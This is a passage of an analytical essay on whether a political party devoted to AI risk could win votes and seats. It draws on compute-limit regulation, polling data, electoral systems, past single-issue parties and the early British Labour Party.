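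Meanwhile the limit would become too lax for newer methods. *Beyond Training* estimates that a capability requiring 10²⁶ operations in training might require only 10²⁴ if the model computes more while it answers, for instance by reasoning at length or trying many solutions. At that ratio, a company could match a model at the party's limit with a hundredth of the training computation. Neither the European nor the American rule counts the computation used while answering. Developers can also reuse parts of existing models, or fine-tune one, which typically takes less than 1% of the computation used to train the original.

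A government can quietly amend a limit set in regulation, but a party that raises its limit looks to its members as if it has given in, and one that lowers it looks as if it keeps demanding more. Founding promises are hard to drop, a complaint that critics of the German Greens make about the closure of nuclear plants. Yet a limit can become outdated quickly. *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders's office published in March 2026, quotes the 2023 open letter that asked for a pause on systems "more powerful than GPT-4". The bill cites this threshold as history, not as a limit, but a party founded on that demand would by 2026 have been calling for a halt to almost everything the leading companies were training.

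His later bill to ban superintelligence had a related problem. It would outlaw any system with one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors announced the bill by saying today's models can already automate such research. By their own description, then, the bill would ban systems already in use. Greg Casar, the co-sponsor, now also wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs better AI. The original bill uses that term once without defining it.

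But Sanders and Casar wrote their bill without an AI party, so any politician who takes up the subject evidently risks loose drafting. A party with specialists on its staff might do better. It could also promise a procedure for updating the threshold instead of a fixed number. European law lets the Commission update the threshold without a full vote of Parliament, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends this feature to other regulators. That paper still favours computing limits because officials can measure them and act before a model is finished.

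A limit might also slow the search for more efficient methods, since researchers need computing power to test their ideas, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) argues. Some ideas need very little, however. The paper estimates that AdamW, a widely used training technique, took about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations to develop. That is roughly one 17-millionth of the operations used in the largest training runs of 2026, so no plausible limit would have stopped its development.

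A party could still fit "a regulator that can halt dangerous training and must review its limits every six months" on a leaflet. Voters would find it harder to check whether the party had kept such a promise, and would have to trust officials they did not elect. That is a real drawback, but a party could answer the objection by writing its manifesto carefully.

### Present harms and corporate power

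AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights, accepts that AI poses long-term risks but thinks superintelligence receives far too much attention (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, does not discuss political parties, but a party focused on superintelligence would extend that attention to elections and legislatures.

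Much of the criticism from Loi and colleagues concerns longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made now. If ten trillion people might live in the future, an action that cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million counts as saving ten million lives, more than almost anything a government could do about biased hiring software would save. The one-in-a-million figure is a guess, because there is no record of repeated extinctions from which to estimate it, but the number of future people is so large that the accuracy of the guess hardly matters. Loi and colleagues also think the method favours dangers that are easy to model. They consider it comparably plausible that violations of rights might weaken democracy until countries could no longer cooperate against any catastrophe, yet this path gets much less attention.

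They call the result an "illusion of neutrality". Almost everybody opposes extinction, so the cause seems apolitical, while questions about who owns AI and whom it harms lose priority. This suits AI companies. Their profits continue if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't, so a company can fund safety research and seem responsible without answering for how it treats its workers or how much water it uses. The paper recommends that governments put rights first, for example by assessing how a system affects people's rights and by giving affected communities a say.

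Part of this criticism does not fit the proposed party. Unlike research grants, a ban on more capable models would directly threaten the companies' plans. Fear of superintelligence also does not depend on concern for future generations. If Paul Christiano is right that a takeover could happen within three years, the victims would be people alive today. The comparison with consumer safety law that William Lawrence made in his campaign for Congress in Michigan does not depend on longtermism either.

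Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the two concerns compete for attention. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Participants read five news items about AI catastrophe, about present harms or about benefits, while a control group read nothing. In two of the experiments, the catastrophe items raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But these items did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people in every group thought more likely than catastrophe.

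In the second experiment, however, readers of the catastrophe items rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. The study is good evidence that a few alarming articles do not make people forget about bias or job losses, but it can't show what happens after years of campaigning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the study also leaves open how legislators, donors and regulators use their limited time and money.

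The evidence on institutions is patchier, but it too shows little sign of crowding out. *Regulating AI* (2026) found that none of the reports it examined from American states' AI committees addressed AI pursuing its own goals or conflicting with human values, compared with about 48% of the academic papers it examined. News coverage also leans towards tangible harms such as misuse and misinformation, according to *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). President Biden's 2023 executive order, which followed months of public argument about extinction, dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as the most powerful models.

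A small party would have less room than a government to address several AI risks at once. A leader who gets one question in a televised debate has to choose whether to talk about extinction or discrimination. But a party that wanted votes would probably talk about harms closer to people's daily lives. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that messages about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation, while concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. AlgorithmWatch might welcome a campaign about such harms, but people who founded the party to prevent extinction would have more reason to worry about their issue being crowded out.

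### Fear as a business strategy

As the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pigman, *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*, 2026). Regulatory capture occurs when companies bend rules, or the officials who enforce them, to their own advantage. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks capture and centralised control are the biggest danger in AI because AI will shape everything people read and hear (TVW, *The AI Regulation Debate*, 2026).

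In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays benefited both Baptists, who believed in them, and bootleggers, who had no legal competitors that day. In the same way, a party of people who sincerely feared AI could help the companies that already lead the industry by supporting rules that restrict their competitors.

Suppose audits, reports and lawyers cost an AI company $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a rival with $50 million would spend 40%. Officials writing the safety tests would need advice from engineers who know the most powerful models, most of whom work for the leading companies. If the rules also banned the free release of trained models, those companies would lose their cheapest competition. The public would pay higher prices and wait longer for useful inventions.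 Patients who died because a drug arrived a year late would never know that a rule had delayed it. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* makes the broader economic case that new technology destroys some jobs but creates more and better-paid ones over time.

A party might make all this worse because it would depend on fear of AI for its support. If tests showed that a danger had passed, a regulator could relax its rules, but a party that admitted this would lose its reason to exist, so its leaders would have an interest in finding a new threat.

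A cruder version of the argument is that the fear is advertising, because a company that warns its product could end civilisation also tells customers how powerful the product is. Townhall's *Bernie Sanders’ War on Big Tech Just Became Their Perfect Ad Campaign* (2026) cites Vice President JD Vance and Nvidia's Jensen Huang in support of this view. This view does not explain warnings from people with nothing to sell, including academics and engineers who left the companies.

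Campaign money gives some support to Sacks's suspicion. Anthropic made large gifts to Public First, and supporters of regulation outspent the industry's allies in the midterms by $44.4 million to $27.9 million, according to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli news report. But the industry's network, Leading the Future, had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 alone. If frightening the public reliably got leading companies the rules they wanted, more of them would be paying for it. Sacks is not neutral either. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies told Weigel that Sacks, Trump's main adviser on AI, represented Big Tech.

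Companies also have less public ways to influence rules. In 2023, industry had seven times as many meetings with the European Commission about AI as civil society groups did, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether talk of extinction drove the investment boom, suggesting that ChatGPT attracted the money and that the rush of investment then made more people worry. Even if Anthropic profits from fear of extinction, the danger may still be real.

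Whether a party would serve the leading companies therefore depends on its programme. Licences for every developer, or a ban on freely released models, would do much of what Sacks fears. A rule covering only the largest training runs would not affect small companies. A cap on capability would stop the leading companies first and let their rivals catch up. A party might be less exposed to corporate money than Public First is, because American companies are barred from donating to national parties, although their founders and employees can donate.

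### A race between countries

A party that won an election and wrote excellent rules would still govern only one country. RedState's *Sanders’ Gift to Beijing* (2026) quotes Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, as saying that if the United States stopped developing advanced AI, "China is unlikely to follow". The article also quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who found parts of the Sanders bill defensible but thought a permanent, one-sided ban was too broad and guaranteed that America would fall behind. *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (Raus, 2026) adds that American defenders need ever better models to resist cyberattacks, while Chinese companies such as DeepSeek keep developing AI.

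The same problem already appears within the United States. In November 2026, voters in ten states backed restrictions on data centres or rejected new ones in 44 of the 45 local votes with complete counts. The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* warns that companies will build in other states, and that a nationwide ban would send them abroad. A party in a small country has even less reach. RegleraAI.nu could win every seat in Sweden's parliament without stopping any of the American or Chinese companies that lead the field.

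Elections might make the AI race with China harder to stop. A rival would accuse the AI party of surrendering to China, and the party's easiest defence would be to sound tough on China too. It might then support chip controls and military spending and say less about a treaty, which would require a deal with the country its voters distrust.

Supporters of a party can answer that governments will not negotiate until somebody at home makes them. Trump rejected global standards for AI at the United Nations in September 2026 and says America cannot "stifle" the technology while it leads China, according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’*. He and Chinese president Xi Jinping held two summits in 2026 that produced little on AI, reports Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*. Neither leader faced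 obvious consequences for the lack of progress.

*Tech backlash and diplomacy*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard, suggests that Congress could attach conditions to funding or defence bills, obliging the White House to open talks with China on limits each side can verify, such as keeping AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. Members of Congress would be more likely to do this if a party threatened to take votes from them over the issue.

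A party could also have its ban take effect only when China and other leading countries accepted the same limits and inspections. That would answer Castro's objection, because no country would have to stop alone, but it would also let any one of those countries block the ban by refusing to sign. Sanders and Casar would instead ban superintelligence at home immediately and use both export controls and agreements to restrain other countries.

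The case for domestic pressure is stronger than the case for a party to supply it. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere followed years of public alarm about fallout, but no American anti-testing party forced it through. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, with most members of both parties in favour. Treaties need the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all vote, and neither party has held that many seats for decades. An AI party might push a president into negotiating with China, but the treaty could still fail if the campaign had led one major party's senators to oppose whatever the AI party supported.

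## Whether enough people would vote on AI risk

An AI party could push a president towards a treaty only if politicians believed it could shift votes, and poll results on whether it could seem to conflict sharply. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. That month, fewer than 1% of voters in a New York Times/Siena survey named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote, according to Infobae's *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (2026).

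Both figures can be right. People can worry about AI without considering it one of the country's main issues, and can consider it a main issue without changing their vote because of it. Advocates often quote the number of people who worry as though it were the number of votes available. A party needs people who would change their vote over AI, and pollsters know least about this group.

### How many people worry

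Poll results depend on the question and on which answers the pollster adds together. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reported in March 2026 that 52% of registered voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, while 47% were not very concerned or not at all. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* found that 85% of Americans were concerned about "loss of human oversight in AI use" in the summer of 2025. Most of the gap comes from Verasight counting the 27% who were "somewhat concerned", a choice that Fox apparently did not offer. Without them, Verasight's figure falls to 58%.

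The two questions also describe different dangers. Loss of oversight could mean a hospital letting software choose treatments without a doctor checking them, which is a much smaller danger than AI taking control of humanity.

Quinnipiac's 73% came after weeks of public warnings from AI researchers. Even then, Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted the government to protect workers. People can want the government to keep AI under human control as a precaution,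 without expecting a disaster.

Some campaigners, however, say the Seismic Foundation found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. That is hard to reconcile with a November 2025 article by the foundation's own staff, in which Trippenbach and colleagues described concern as "holding steady" at around 60% across various polls. The foundation's large survey questioned about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, and the results were published the next month in *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). A single survey cannot measure a fall over two years, so the 67% probably comes from an earlier poll with different wording or different countries. Even if concern did fall, the fall would have ended before the warnings of 2026.

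In the American polls, at least half of respondents express serious concern about losing control of AI, and the share is higher if "somewhat concerned" counts. A party would need votes from only a small fraction of these people.

### How many rank AI among their main issues

The highest figure for AI's importance to voters comes from NBC's exit poll in November 2026, in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most crucial issue. American networks have usually shared one exit poll, so the two reports are probably not independent evidence.

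Voters can call any number of issues a major factor. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), registered voters rated 16 issues one at a time. AI was "very important" to 44% of them and came 11th, just behind abortion and gun policy. Adding up the percentages for all 16 issues shows that the average voter called about eight of them very important, so someone who gave AI that rating could still care more about seven other issues.

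Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, limits this by asking for priorities. In *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, Boudreau (2026) reported that 16% of Americans named AI as a priority for the president and Congress in September, up from 7% in December 2025. The cost of living was named by 60%, jobs and the economy by 44%, and health care by 38%. These figures total more than 100%, so people could choose more than one priority. By the autumn, the figure for AI had reached 21%, three times the December level.

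The Times/Siena question was the strictest, since it allowed only one answer. Only 11 of more than 1,500 people named AI or data centres, according to El País' *La influencia de la IA en las elecciones de Estados Unidos*. AI ranked 19th, but a handful of different answers could have moved it several places. Allowing for sampling error, the true share was probably between 0.4% and 1.3%.

| Poll (2026) | What it asked people to do | Result for AI |
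|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll, November | Say how large a factor AI and data centres were | 56% crucial or major |
| Pew Research Center, published October | Rate each of 16 issues | 44% very important |
| Navigator, autumn | Choose several priorities for the government | 21% |
| New York Times/Siena, September | Name the single most important issue | under 1% |

Timing also explains a little of the spread. The Times/Siena poll interviewed people on 8–13 September, shortly after the researchers' warnings, and El País observed that AI safety had become a major political issue in the ten days after the pollsters settled their questions. Salience kept rising that autumn, but Navigator's increase from 16% to 21% is far too small to explain a gap between 1% and 56%, so most of the difference must come from the questions.

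Over the same months, the share of people who treat AI as a priority tripled, while support for more regulation grew much less. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put that support at 66%, up six points since December, with only 12% wanting less. This is encouraging for anyone trying to raise the subject, since most people already wanted more regulation and mainly had to start caring more about AI.

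Warnings about extinction may be a poor way to make people care more about AI risk. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about extinction performed worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. They also found that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and summits of 2023 and rose only in August 2025, after news reports linked a teenager's suicide to a chatbot.

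A randomised trial by Social Change Lab, published in March 2026, supports the same conclusion. It measured 3,467 British adults' willingness to act after they read about different AI harms. Environmental harm scored 100 on its index and extinction scored 14. More than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. This is better evidence than a stated intention, but signing a petition is a much smaller step than leaving one's party. Both studies also predate the warnings of September 2026, which involved better-known people and more capable systems.

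### How many would change their vote

A Quinnipiac poll came closest to asking whether people would vote on AI risk. Nearly three-quarters of voters said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported stricter guardrails on AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). Tim Malloy, an analyst for the poll, described the choice as one between a candidate who wants to slow AI down a bit and one who wants to charge ahead. The question didn't mention the candidate's party or views on taxes or abortion, so respondents didn't have to weigh AI against them.

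In real elections, party loyalty and other issues also affect how people vote. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Most voters who opposed data centres backed Democrats, but many of them would have done so regardless. After the election, Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026) reported that voters sided with progressives on AI by a double-digit margin. They did the same on living costs, health care, corruption and the Iran war, so the result doesn't show that AI decided anyone's vote.

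Researchers could measure the effect better by asking people to choose between pairs of invented candidates whose party, tax policy and AI policy vary at random. If strict AI rules made a candidate three percentage points more likely to be chosen, and sharing the voter's party added 40 points, AI policy would change a voter's choice only when the candidates were otherwise almost equally appealing. ASVA's voter pledges measure something similar, though less reliably.

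For now, polls can only set rough limits on an AI party's share of the vote. If everyone who put AI first in the Times/Siena survey voted for the party, and nobody else did, it would win about 0.7%. To reach 3%, it would need roughly one in seven of the people who call AI a priority in Navigator's polls. That is conceivable, but some of them want the government to promote AI, and the rest also care about prices, jobs and which of the two large parties governs.

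The party would have one advantage because voters do not clearly favor either large party on AI. In the Times/Siena survey, 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on AI, 40% trusted Democrats more, and 18% had no view, compared with 3% on immigration. A new party would not have to displace one that voters already associate with the issue, as a new environmental party would. But Democrats or Republicans could also take up the issue, and they already have candidates, money and voters. Distrust of both parties also does not mean that people want a third. When Navigator asked in October who should regulate AI, Americans most trusted independent experts outside both government and the industry, which is more encouraging for think tanks than for a party.

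### Votes against data centres

Opposition to data centres has already won votes. In November 2026 opponents won all but one of the 45 local votes in the Center for AI Safety's count. Other published totals differ, largely because there is no agreed definition of a data-centre vote. A list made on election night leaves out places still counting, while a longer list might include advisory questions, or zoning and tax measures that affect data centres without naming them. The choice of list affects the total more than the conclusion, because opponents won almost every contest.

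But these places are not a fair sample of the country. Of the roughly 3,100 counties and 19,500 municipalities in the United States, those that voted were mostly places where a developer wanted to build and residents had organised against it. National polls are a better guide, and they also find clear majorities against local data centres. In Pew's survey, 61% of voters disliked leaders who supported data centres nearby, and 8% liked such leaders.

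Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply, Annenberg survey finds* (2026) gives a strong reason to think that most of these people are not voting against superintelligence, which is inconvenient for an AI party. Opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% between the spring and the summer of 2026, while the share of Americans who expected AI to harm the country stayed at 39% and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate it stayed at 68%.

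Annenberg also found that 54% of people who never used AI expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of frequent users. Yet opposition to data centres hardly varied with AI use. If that opposition were mainly a fear of AI, frequent users should have been much less opposed.

Other polls find a stronger connection between opinion of AI and opposition to data centres. CBS News reported that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who expected it to help were more open to them. In Boudreau's figures, local opposition rose from 32% in December to 58% in September, while opinion of AI went from a net eight points favourable to nine points unfavourable. Her comparison covers nine months and Annenberg's about four, so opinion of AI may be worsening too slowly for the shorter study to detect. Dislike of AI probably adds to the opposition,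 but local grievances seem to explain why opposition grew so fast.

The reasons people give support this. Boudreau found that the most common worries about data centres were higher energy costs, at 44%, and scarce water, at 38%. In the Times/Siena survey, nearly a third of opponents mentioned climate or the environment, while 18% of opponents expressed general distrust of AI without a specific reason. Since 61% of voters opposed data centres, that 18% is about 11% of all voters. That is many more people than an AI party would need, but only some of them had loss of control in mind, and the interviewers never asked about AI safety.

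A developer can also satisfy many opponents without making AI any safer, by paying for its own power plant, recycling its water or moving to another county. In the Times/Siena survey, 56% of opponents preferred limits on construction to an outright ban. An alliance between these opponents and people who fear superintelligence could win a moratorium and then break up once electricity bills came down.

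Established politicians have already taken up the cause. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, both made data centres central to their campaigns. A new party would have to explain to these voters why they should leave a candidate who already agreed with them and could win.

### What 3% of the vote would win

Suppose an AI party nevertheless won 3% of the national vote, about four times the share of American voters who rank AI or data centres as their top issue. Its number of seats would depend almost entirely on the country.

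The Dutch lower house has 150 seats, so each one takes about 0.67% of the vote. A party with 3% of the vote would have enough for 4.5 seats. It would win four and probably miss a fifth, because the formula for sharing out leftover seats favours larger parties. In 2017 the Dutch pensioners' party 50PLUS won 3.1% and got four seats.

If seats were strictly proportional to votes, a party with 3% of the vote would win about 19 of the 630 seats in Germany's Bundestag. Under the 5% threshold it would win none, unless it won three constituencies. In Britain and the United States, a party with 3% in every district would lose all of them by a wide margin.

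| Chamber | Total seats | What happens to 3% of the vote | Seats won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch House of Representatives | 150 | Buys 4.5 seats, rounded down | 4 |
| German Bundestag | 630 | Falls below the 5% threshold | 0 |
| British House of Commons | 650 | Wins no constituency | 0 |
| US House of Representatives | 435 | Wins no district | 0 |

The British party would also lose money on deposits. A candidate for the Commons pays £500 and gets it back only with at least 5% of the vote, so a party that stood in all 632 seats in Great Britain and fell short of 5% in each would lose £316,000.

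The British result assumes that the party's voters are spread evenly across the country. The Scottish National Party won 48 seats in 2019 with 3.9% of the British vote, because all of its voters were in Scotland. Data-centre disputes are local, but they do not give an AI party a similar stronghold, because majorities in cities, suburbs and rural areas all opposed new data centres in the states that CBS News examined. Opposition that broad does help to pass a local ballot measure.

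The calculation also treats the 3% as fixed, although fear of a wasted vote would drive away more of the party's supporters in Germany than in the Netherlands. It might drive away fewer Germans in a European election, where Germany fills 96 seats without a threshold and 3% of the vote would win about three.

However, the places where a new party could most easily win seats may have fewer voters worried about AI. About 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons say that AI already harms society, compared with 35% of people in continental Europe, where seats are easier to win, according to Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*. YouGov's *English speaking western countries more negative about AI than western Europeans* found a similar divide across nine countries, including Denmark, Germany, Italy and Spain. But opinion on the continent is less settled, and a party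 could still win over the 41% to 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary who gave neutral answers about AI's merits or did not know.

### Parties built on one cause or on technology

Several parties have tried to turn a neglected cause or an interest in technology into seats, with very mixed results.

| Party | Founded | Best national election | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|
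| Party for the Animals, Netherlands | 2002 | 3.8%, 6 of 150 seats (2021) | 3 seats in 2025 |
| Pirate Party, Sweden | 2006 | 0.7%, no seats (2010) | Lost its European seats in 2014 |
| Pirate Party, Germany | 2006 | 2.2%, no seats (2013) | Out of every state parliament by 2017 |
| Pirate Party, Czech Republic | 2009 | 10.8%, 22 of 200 seats (2017) | 18 seats in 2025, shared with Greens |
| Pirate Party, Iceland | 2012 | 14.5%, 10 of 63 seats (2016) | 3.0%, no seats in 2024 |
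| Party for rejuvenation research, Germany | 2015 | 0.1%, no seats (2021) | Still without a seat |
| Climate Party, Britain | 2022 | No seats | About 50 votes in a 2023 by-election |
| Team Mirai, Japan | 2025 | Almost 7%, 11 of 465 seats (2026) | First lower-house term |

The Party for the Animals is the most hopeful example for an AI party. It won about 0.5% of the vote at its first national election, in 2003, but 1.8% in 2006, which gave it two seats, and it has been in parliament ever since. Its founder, Marianne Thieme, compared it to a pacemaker in a marathon, who makes the other runners go faster without expecting to win. In 2011, when the party still had only two seats, the lower house passed her bill to ban slaughter without stunning by a wide margin. The upper house rejected it the following year.

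So a tiny party can get a bill through one chamber if enough larger parties already sympathise. Under Britain's electoral rules, Thieme would almost certainly not have been in parliament to propose the bill. The party also lasted by expanding from a single issue to a full programme, much of it about the environment and economic growth, which gives its voters reasons to keep voting for it when animals are out of the news.

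The Pirate parties first campaigned on file-sharing, copyright and online privacy. Like AI risk, these were technical subjects that a devoted minority thought politicians did not understand. In April 2009 a Swedish court convicted the men behind The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing website, and the Swedish party's membership rose sharply. The party won 7.1% of the vote in the European election that June, but less than 1% in the national election fifteen months later. A frightening incident might bring an AI party a similar surge in support, but the party would need an election soon afterwards.

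Germany's Pirates rose and fell almost as quickly. They won 8.9% in Berlin in 2011 and entered three more state parliaments the next year. They then quarrelled in public about their leaders and what they stood for beyond the internet. In the 2013 federal election they won 2.2% and no seats, though that share would have won three seats in the Dutch parliament. Iceland's Pirates did much better for a time, after the financial crash and the Panama Papers had discredited the older parties, but in 2024 they won 3%, the same share as the imagined AI party, and lost all their seats.

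Of the four, only the Czech Pirates still hold seats in a national parliament. They campaigned on corruption, housing and digital public services as well as internet freedom, and they held ministries between 2021 and 2024. Their record supports Kuperman's decision to give his proposed party a full programme, and the commenter's doubt that many people would vote on one technical subject alone.

Germany's party for rejuvenation research campaigns almost entirely for state funding of medical research into reversing ageing. Ageing kills far more people each year than any technology, and most people would like to stay healthy for longer, yet the party has never won more than about 0.2% in a federal or European election. Hardly anyone disagrees with its aim, but few people think of it as an election issue. A party devoted only to preventing extinction would have a similar problem.

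Many British voters consider climate at elections, but the Climate Party had no success with it. The party hoped to win over pro-business voters in Conservative seats who wanted faster emissions cuts. Those voters could already choose the Greens, the Liberal Democrats or Labour, which were all better known. No established British party is closely identified with AI risk, so an AI party might face less competition at first, though the Greens' plan and Alex Sobel's bill suggest that this is changing.

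Team Mirai grew faster than the others. It won one upper-house seat two months after it launched, and its eleven lower-house seats followed within a year. Japan fills 176 of its 465 lower-house seats proportionally, and 7% of those is about twelve, so the proportional seats account for its success.

Its voters were also responding to a promise rather than to fear. The party says it will use AI to make government work better, so its supporters can expect some benefit within a few years. A party that warns of superintelligence would be asking people to vote to prevent a disaster, and if the disaster never happened, they could not be sure that the party had prevented it.

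## What the labour parties show about building on an organised membership

The Pirates, the Climate Party and Germany's party for rejuvenation research had to find their supporters one at a time. Britain's Labour Party began with trade unions that already had hundreds of thousands of members, whose subscriptions helped pay for its candidates. Even with that start, Labour first formed a government in January 1924, almost 24 years after its founding conference in February 1900.

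### Working men in the Liberal Party

Trade unionists first tried to enter Parliament through an existing party. An act of 1867 gave the vote to male householders in towns, and in 1874 two miners, Alexander Macdonald and Thomas Burt, won seats as Liberals. Such MPs became known as Lib-Labs. The Labour Representation League, which backed them, had 14 candidates at that election. According to the Labour Representation Committee (1901), which later became the Labour Party, two of the four candidates in straight fights won, and all ten who faced a split vote lost.

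The unions needed few MPs to win their most urgent demand, the repeal of a law under which courts could jail strikers for picketing. Gladstone's Liberal government had refused to repeal it, and in 1874 some working-class voters supported Conservatives against the more reactionary Liberals (Hudson, 2003, *The History of the Lib-Labs*). The new Conservative government repealed the law in 1875, when only two working men sat in the Commons. Having lost its main purpose, the League soon faded.

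There were 11 Lib-Labs in 1885 and ten in 1892. Liberal leaders in London wanted more, and set up a small fund to help. But local Liberal associations chose the candidates, and expected those candidates to pay their own election costs and contribute to the local party. The associations in working-class constituencies were often the poorest, so they most needed a rich candidate. Keir Hardie, a former miner who later led Labour, failed to get the Liberal nomination in Mid-Lanark in 1888. Ramsay MacDonald, another future Labour leader, left the Liberals in 1894 after the party in Sheffield picked an employer as its candidate.

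Miners had more success because they dominated the electorate in some districts and their union could finance candidates. In Morpeth, Burt's union was strong enough to force the sitting MP to retire. For everyone else, the obstacle was a local committee. Today an American candidate worried about AI can get round such a committee by winning a primary.

### The Taff Vale judgment

In 1899 the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the unions' national assembly, voted by 546,000 to 434,000 to call a conference on getting more working men into Parliament. The miners, who could already get into Parliament through the Liberals, voted against. The conference created the Labour Representation Committee, an alliance of unions and three socialist societies, the smallest of which, the Fabian Society, had 861 members.

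By February 1901 the committee had 41 affiliated unions with 353,070 members, but an income of only £243. Unions paid ten shillings a year for every thousand members, or about an eighth of a penny per member. In the 1900 general election the committee's 15 candidates won 62,698 votes and two seats. Hardie won one, and the other went to Richard Bell, a railway union leader who had cooperated with the local Liberal and later joined the Liberal Party.

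Union support was still "fitful and tepid", according to the TUC's *The Taff Vale decision*. Then a court ruling meant that any large strike could financially ruin the union that called it. Workers on the Taff Vale Railway in South Wales had gone on strike, and the company sued their union for its losses. In July 1901 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the company could do so. The union had to pay £23,000 in damages, or £42,000 including legal costs.

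The committee sent out about 25,000 copies of a circular explaining what the Taff Vale ruling meant for unions. The number of affiliated trade unionists rose to 455,450 by early 1902 (Labour Representation Committee, 1902) and to 847,315 a year later (Beer, *History of British Socialism, Vol. II*). The ruling was probably the main reason, although the committee was also holding local conferences around the country, and a by-election victory in 1902 made joining look more worthwhile.

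The grievance suited a political campaign unusually well because a court had already ordered the payment, so nobody had to be convinced that the danger was real, and a single act of Parliament could remove that danger. People who fear superintelligence have to persuade others of a harm that has not happened, and they disagree about the remedy.

In February 1903 the committee asked for a penny a year per member, about eight times the old rate, to pay Labour MPs £200 a year and a quarter of their election costs, according to the Gisborne Times' *Labor Members* (1903). Parliament paid MPs nothing until 1911, so a working man could not otherwise afford to be one. A penny from each of 847,315 members came to about £3,500, enough to pay 17 MPs if none of it was spent on elections.

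### The secret pact of 1903

Money and members did not protect Labour from the spoiler effect, since a Labour candidate and a Liberal in the same seat could both lose to a Conservative. The Liberals also had reason to worry about a split vote, because Labour was winning seats. David Shackleton won Clitheroe for Labour unopposed in 1902, and Arthur Henderson beat both a Conservative and a Liberal in Barnard Castle in 1903.

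In February 1903 Jesse Herbert, an aide to the Liberal chief whip, urged an agreement with Labour that would let the Liberals save their money for more winnable seats, according to the Journal of Liberal History's *On This Day*. The whip, Herbert Gladstone, then made a secret deal with MacDonald. Liberal leaders would try to keep their candidates out of about 50 seats, and Labour would encourage its supporters to vote Liberal elsewhere.

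Leicester shows how the deal worked. The city elected two MPs, and each voter had two votes. In 1900 MacDonald stood there against two Liberals and a Conservative and came last with 4,164 votes. Prospect's *Who would benefit from a Reform-Tory pact* (2025) describes how the local Liberals agreed in 1903 to run only one candidate at the next election. This left each of their supporters with a spare vote. MacDonald won 14,685 votes in 1906 and took the second seat.

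In England that year, Labour won 24 of the 31 seats it fought under the pact and three of the 14 it fought outside it, according to *Partisan Realignment and Electoral Arrangement in Britain* (Stephens, 1982). Two Scottish victories brought the total to 29. Stephens found that the two groups of English seats had similar populations, densities and turnout, and attributed the difference to the pact. But he did not compare union strength, and MacDonald had every reason to bargain for the seats where unions were strongest, so the pact's effect was probably somewhat smaller than the difference suggests. It was still large, since in January 1910 Labour won 40 of the 42 seats where the Liberals stood aside and none where they did not.

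Labour won 4.3% of the seats in 1906 with 4.8% of the vote. It could do so because it contested only 50 seats, mostly in large industrial towns with many union members, and faced no Liberal candidate in most of them.

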